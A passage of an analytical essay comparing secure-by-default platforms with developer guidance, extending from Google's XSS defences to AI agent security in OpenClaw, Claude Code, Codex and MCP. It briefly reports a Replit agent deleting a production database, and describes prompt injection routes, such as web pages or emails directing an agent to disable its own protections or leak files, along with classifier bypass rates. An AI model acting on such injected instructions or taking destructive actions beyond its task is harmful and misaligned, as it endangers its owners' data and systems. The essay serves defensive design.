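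A framework can require every request to pass a permission check, but somebody still has to decide who may see what, such as whether a company's email assistant should let the sales team search the legal department's messages. Kern acknowledges in a 2024 article that the details of such policies usually depend on the application. Finifter and Wagner found no framework in any language that automatically prevented users from bypassing access rules.

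Moving existing software to safer tools also takes time. The product whose XSS vulnerabilities fell from 10 to 1 had a few tens of front-end engineers, who needed about a year to rewrite most of the code that broke the new rules. Elsewhere, Google exempted old code from the rules so that it would still compile, then replaced it gradually or waited for it to go out of use. The Android team likewise left most of its older C and C++ code in place and concentrated on new code.

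Safe defaults also depend on people who understand the flaw well. Google's specialists had to identify the dangerous functions, design replacements and judge requests for exemptions. Even Rust has an "unsafe" mode for tasks such as controlling hardware, and about 4% of Android's Rust code uses it. After the near miss in 2025, the Android team began preparing a new training module on using this mode safely.

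Finally, these tools prevent accidents but not deliberate shortcuts. Kern describes how a programmer could turn untrusted text into a `TrustedSqlString` by copying it one character at a time from an approved list. He says this isn't a significant problem at Google, because such code is so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. A coding agent trying to make a program compile might be more likely to write it, although Kern doesn't discuss this.

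### Companies without Google's systems

Wang and colleagues list four conditions that made their programme easier to run. Google reviews all code before accepting it, keeps nearly all of it in one repository, requires designated owners to approve changes to certain files, and compiles everything with the same tools. A company whose teams use different languages and separate repositories would have to set up the checks many times, and a team could leave them out without anyone noticing.

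Some parts of the approach are still easy to copy. Any company can start a new project in a memory-safe language or choose a framework that encodes text automatically. Google has published its compiler checks and safe web functions for others to use. Attack & Defense's *Finding and Fixing DOM-based XSS with Static Analysis* (2021) describes a similar automated check that Mozilla developed for the Firefox browser, whose interface uses the same languages as a web page. But Mozilla, like Google, is a large software developer with security specialists, so its example is weak evidence about small firms.

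Existing websites are harder to change. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe that several defences against XSS have seen limited adoption because they require major changes to websites or browsers, or slow programs down. They were proposing a defence that doesn't require such changes, so they had some reason to emphasise the difficulty.

A small company may find exemptions the hardest part to reproduce. Kern suggests that a small project can enforce the rules with just a simple text search for banned functions. But in a four-person start-up, the developer who wants an exemption may also be the person who approves it. She would then need to understand the danger herself, or the company would have to pay an outside reviewer.

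### Comparing defaults with training

None of these studies trained one group of developers, gave another a safe default, and counted the same flaw in both groups' work, so the comparison between training and safe defaults is indirect.

Safe defaults probably work better than training for flaws like XSS. In Kharma and colleagues' study, weaknesses fell by 31.5% immediately after training. Google reports that, with safe defaults, XSS almost disappeared from hundreds of deployed applications and stayed rare for years. The difference is large enough to support this conclusion even if Google's account is somewhat flattering.

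But Google chose flaws that a compiler can detect reliably once developers use the right types. Kharma and colleagues counted many kinds of weakness, including some that no compiler could recognise. Mistakes in access rules roughly halved after their training, and Finifter and Wagner found no automatic protection against this kind of flaw. An employer whose framework already prevents XSS might therefore gain more from a course on access rules than from another lesson on XSS.

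## Defaults for agents and the division of responsibility

Google could build protection against XSS into its web tools because almost no page needs to run a stranger's text as code. Some protections for agents are just as general. Hardly any email assistant needs the passwords stored on the machine it runs on, so a platform can block access to them for every assistant built on it. But the platform's developers can't know whether a particular assistant should send a customer's contract to the customer's accountant.

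### Seven protections and who can set them

The table divides seven common protections between the builder and the platform (whoever supplies the software that runs the agent). The entries are judgements about a typical agent, and the division varies between products.

| Protection | Who can set it | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Platform, though the builder chooses which files to let in | Commands that reach other files and programs | Some tasks fail or need an exception |
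| Network limits | Platform can start with no access; builder lists the sites the task needs | Sending data to an attacker's server | Somebody has to maintain the list |
| Narrow credentials | Builder, if the connected service offers them | Use of access the task doesn't need | Setup for every service, and again when the task changes |
| Tool permissions | Platform can start with few tools; builder adds the rest | Every action that needs a missing tool | Lost functions |
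| Authentication between agent and tools | Platform can require it; builder decides who gets access | Strangers calling the tools directly | Logins and keys to manage |
| Approval prompts | Platform can ask by default; builder knows which actions matter | Actions that an attentive person would refuse | Interruptions, and less attention to each one |
| Logging | Platform can record every action; builder decides who reads the records | Nothing directly, but it helps people notice an attack and trace it | Storage, staff time and private data in the logs |

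The general protections leave a large gap. An email assistant in a perfect sandbox can still attach a confidential file to a reply, because it must be able to send replies. Network limits don't prevent this either, since they have to allow the mail service. The builder can close this gap by restricting which messages the assistant may search and whom it may write to.

A builder can also draw the sandbox's boundary in the wrong place. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent made by the company Replit deleted a production database. The sandbox configuration had given the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

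They also surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written rules. Every product relied on at least one of these, so someone always had to make security decisions for the agent. In some products, the written rules were ordinary sentences addressed to the model, and a successful prompt injection can override them.

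### OpenClaw's strict and permissive defaults

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers and message through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web and install extensions. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that this whole class of agents, not just one careless project, is insecure by default because such agents combine untrusted input, independent action, extensions and privileged access.

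Eykholt and colleagues, who carried out the IBM penetration tests, also examined OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. They found many layers of protection. Owners could restrict who talked to the agent and which tools it used, tools could run in containers, and a malware-scanning service checked add-ons called skills. But the main session, where the owner talks to the agent, ran outside any sandbox by default and usually had all the owner's privileges. In theory, an instruction hidden in a web page could make the agent edit OpenClaw's own settings or code and switch off its protections one by one.

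The defaults were much stricter about who could reach the agent. According to OpenClaw's security documentation from May 2026, a stranger who messaged the agent got a pairing code, and the agent ignored the message until the owner approved the sender. The central program, called the gateway, accepted connections only from the same computer and required a secret token. Setup generated the token, so it protected even owners who did not know what it was for.

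Once a message got through, the agent could run commands on the owner's computer without asking. OpenClaw's developers called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because they assume that each installation has one trusted operator. That assumption is reasonable for who gives the agent orders, but it doesn't cover the text the agent reads while carrying them out. The developers acknowledge that emails, web pages and attachments can contain hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. The attacker in the email assistant example would therefore not need a pairing code.

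OpenClaw's developers also published a hardened configuration, which they said takes 60 seconds to apply. It denies commands, keeps file access within one folder and removes several tools. It is still guidance, because an owner has to find it, recognise the need for it and accept the loss of functions. An audit command can automatically repair some settings, such as loose file permissions and open group chats, but the developers don't list sandboxing among these repairs.

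### Rules that are easy to get wrong

An OpenClaw owner can set access rules for the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and some rules override others. Eykholt and colleagues think this makes mistakes likely, and the developers' list of audit checks suggests which ones. An owner might fill in detailed settings for the sandbox's container but leave the sandbox itself switched off. She might give every agent a minimal set of tools and forget that one agent has its own, broader profile. Or she might add a dangerous shell command to a list of blocked commands without realising that the list matches only OpenClaw's own command names, not the text passed to the shell.

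In each case the agent keeps working, just as the shops did when their libcurl setting had disabled the name check. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes a command that shows whether a session is in a sandbox and which setting decided it. An owner who runs it will discover the first mistake immediately. But, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, no audit can detect that a valid rule differs from what the owner meant. For example, an audit will not flag a rule that lets an agent read a folder if the owner has forgotten that her tax returns are in it.

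A course could more easily teach owners to run the audit and test their own rules than teach them the rules themselves, because the rules change.

### What changed in OpenClaw after February

OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026. Rudolph (2026) writes in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that it contained roughly half of all the code changes ever merged into the project, including changes to security. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing was still off by default in September, and commands still ran on the owner's computer without approval prompts.

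The sandbox is strict once an owner turns it on. Its standard container has no network access, can't change its own system files and doesn't run with administrator rights. If an owner explicitly tells a tool to run in the sandbox when none is set up, the command fails instead of running unprotected. Building the sandbox was presumably the hard part, and it is already available to every owner, but each has to know to turn it on.

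Some other defaults became stricter and some looser. In May, the agent's gateway tool could change a few of OpenClaw's settings directly. By October it could change none, as OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains, though under the default permission mode an agent could still request permitted changes through another tool without anyone approving them. In May, the installer scanned plugins and blocked those with critical findings. By October it had stopped doing this, and instead warned about unfamiliar sources and let owners supply their own blocking policy.

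By October, agents could also send messages from one chat service to another by default. Updates applied this default unless the owner had explicitly forbidden it, so an owner who had relied on a restriction without writing it into the settings could have lost it. Setting security options explicitly, as Georgiev and colleagues advise, would have helped here, though it wouldn't have helped Amazon.

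Owners could not fix some flaws in OpenClaw themselves. The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). In one recurring problem, permissions were lost as a request passed through several steps, so even a correctly written rule could fail to protect an owner. OpenClaw's developers fixed everything that needed action, and owners receive the fixes when they update.

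### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user before running a command that might be risky. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change with unusually detailed data on how people respond to permission prompts.

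Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

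Testers also became less careful during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Having a person check the commands that the classifier allowed would have helped very little, since testers caught only six of them.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, and it has a commercial reason to prefer a mode that lets its agent run for hours without interruption. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely. At the very least, the result suggests that builders can't count on a tired employee to catch the one malicious reply among forty.

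Many users had already removed the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Others wrote broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command and therefore nearly everything a shell can do. Auto mode ignores these rules while it is on but leaves them in the settings file.

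People were more willing to challenge larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Many of those plans may simply have been poor, so the figure is weak evidence about security. Still, it suggests that an email assistant should ask one meaningful question, such as whether to send these three files to this new address, instead of many routine ones.

A sandbox can also reduce how often an agent asks for permission. Claude Code's sandbox has two modes, and Anthropic says both apply the same limits on file and network access. Sandboxed commands run automatically in one mode and go through the usual permission process in the other. The automatic mode saves users time, so they have less reason to turn the sandbox off.

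### Codex, and a test of both products

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, which limits where it can write and whether it can use the network. It has to ask before exceeding those limits. Wang, Li and Tian contrast this with Aider, a coding tool that has no sandbox. They consider Aider's open design convenient but prone to incidents, and Codex's closed design safe but obstructive.

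OpenAI (2026) reports that it runs Codex internally under requirements that employees can't override, including one that Codex must always work inside a sandbox. Codex can reach sites on an approved list, can't reach certain others, and needs approval for any site it hasn't used before. A second model reviews requests to leave the sandbox and approves the low-risk ones. The logs include users' prompts, approval decisions and the results of each tool, so that the security team can find out what the agent did and why.

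These employees presumably know more about agents than most builders do, yet OpenAI still chose enforced protections. Knowledge was essential to the arrangement, but only a few people needed it in detail. For example, someone had to work out that viewing a proposed code change on GitHub is harmless enough to permit outside the sandbox.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run an independent test comparing the permission modes of both products, with 72 prompt injection scenarios run ten times each against versions from July 2026. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.8% in the mode where a second model reviews requests. This comparison doesn't isolate the sandbox's effect, because Full Access removes both the sandbox and the review. OpenAI also updated the reviewing model shortly before Anthropic published the results.

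On average, 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded when Claude Code skipped its permission checks, and none did in auto mode. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of mode. Only the supplier can train a more resistant model, and every builder who uses it benefits. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to a particular model could do better. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the auto mode classifier directly and still got 7% of its attacks through after Anthropic had strengthened it.

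Products that ask for approval also differ in what an approval covers. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, reviewed seven programs that connect models to MCP servers. They rated Claude Code's risk low to medium, Google's Gemini CLI medium, and the code editor Cursor medium to high, although all three have some form of confirmation. One reported attack on Cursor worked because users approved a server's configuration only once, so an attacker could change it afterwards and repeatedly run code on the user's machine. Teaching users to read approval prompts carefully wouldn't have helped, because Cursor didn't ask for approval again after the change.

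### What suppliers, the protocol and the law require

The suppliers still leave important decisions to builders, as with OpenAI's advice on approving sensitive actions and Google's rule on screening for injections. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised running the agent in an isolated environment even with the classifier on. To follow this advice, a builder has to know which actions are sensitive, which changes are high-stakes and how to isolate a program.

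The Model Context Protocol leaves even more up to developers. Its November 2025 specification makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over the web "should" follow the protocol's OAuth scheme, and there "should" be a person who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" means that developers may do otherwise for a good reason. The specification also states that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles. A server on the public internet with no login can therefore comply fully with the specification, and Zhou and colleagues found more than 3,000 servers with no login.

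Local servers may not need a login, so a template could let them run without one but refuse outside connections until the builder adds a login. OpenClaw's gateway already works roughly like this.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require secure default configurations in many hardware and software products sold in the EU. The requirement applies where a manufacturer's risk assessment shows that it is relevant, and users must be able to restore the default configuration. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a custom-made product. Under the Act's 2024 timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and most other duties begin on December 11, 2027.

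The Act doesn't specify whether an agent's sandbox must be on, so regulators and standards bodies will have to work out what a secure default means for agents. It also largely exempts open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. It may therefore impose few obligations on a volunteer project but many on a company that sells a product built on that project.

Cloud companies have long published lists that divide security duties between themselves and their customers. Eykholt and colleagues observe that developers of agents often leave these duties to the model, through vague instructions, or to end users who can't fully judge the risk. OpenClaw's developers state explicitly that they usually take no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a boundary such as a login, a policy or a sandbox. Owners who read this know that they have to put a boundary in place,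 but someone who installs OpenClaw without reading it has a model that outsiders can manipulate and no sandbox to protect her files from it.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the default matters. Suppose guidance reaches 50% of builders, 60% of those apply it, 70% of those do so correctly, and 80% of those keep the protection in place. The guidance then protects about 17% of applications (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168). If a platform turns on the same protection for everyone and 15% of builders turn it off, 85% of applications are protected.

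Guidance would have to improve a lot to protect as many applications as the default does. If it reached every builder, the share of applications it protects would rise from 17% to 34%. If each of the four steps succeeded 90% of the time, that share would be 66%. Guidance would match the default only if each step succeeded about 96% of the time.

But a default may block only some attacks, and builders may turn it off more often. The next table shows the share of attacks stopped across all applications, assuming that attackers target them equally and that guidance stops every attack where builders follow it fully.

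| Invented scenario | Stopped by guidance | Stopped by the default |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures; the default stops every attack | 17% | 85% |
| 60% of builders turn the default off | 17% | 40% |
| 15% turn it off, and it stops only 15% of attacks where it is on | 17% | 13% |
| One company trains everyone and checks the result (100%, 90%, 85%, 95%); 15% turn the default off, and it stops half of attacks | 73% | 43% |

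With the starting figures, guidance does better only if the default stops fewer than about 20% of attacks. Approval prompts might be that weak. If they stay on in three quarters of sessions and people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's data, the prompts stop about 10% of attacks. The last scenario favours guidance because an employer can make a course compulsory and inspect the work afterwards.

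A builder can also have both a default and guidance. Suppose the default stops half of attacks, such as those that run commands on the machine, and guidance covers the other half, such as those that misuse the assistant's legitimate access to mail. Together they stop about 51% of attacks, with the default contributing 42.5 percentage points. The total would rise by 7.5 points if every builder kept the default on, and by almost 17 points if guidance succeeded in half of applications instead of 17%. Once a good default is in place, most of the remaining improvement may therefore have to come from builders.

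### The case for leaving decisions to builders

The best argument for relying on builders is that they know what the agent is for. Wang, Li and Tian use the example of an agent that wants to delete all the temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, and no general rule captures it. Somebody who installed OpenClaw to reorganise her documents has no use for an agent that can't open them. A strict default may make her less safe, because she may turn off all the protections and never turn them back on. Many Android developers did something similar with encrypted connections, as did many Claude Code users with approval prompts.

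OpenClaw's history gives this argument some support. People wanted an assistant that could act on their real computers, and a version that could only chat might never have attracted 933 contributors to a single release.

The argument is strongest against defaults that offer no narrow exception. If the only choices are a sealed sandbox and full access, users with work to do will choose full access. A platform can instead start with the sandbox closed and prompt the user to select the folder the agent needs. Users can make that choice well because it requires knowing their own documents, not how containers work. The agent then gets access to that folder but not to the user's passwords.

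Understanding the task also doesn't mean that a builder knows about attacks. The company behind the email assistant knows that customers often ask for copies of their invoices, but it may not know that an email can instruct the assistant to attach someone else's invoice. When a builder connects a mailbox, a platform could ask whose messages the assistant may search for each customer. The builder would then have to make a decision she might otherwise have overlooked, though the platform couldn't tell whether she had decided well.

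She would also have to decide who can receive attachments, which actions need a person's approval and who will read the logs. A supplier can provide a form for each decision, with a cautious default. The cautious default for attachments is to allow no recipients, and she will have a reason to change it when a customer first asks for an invoice.
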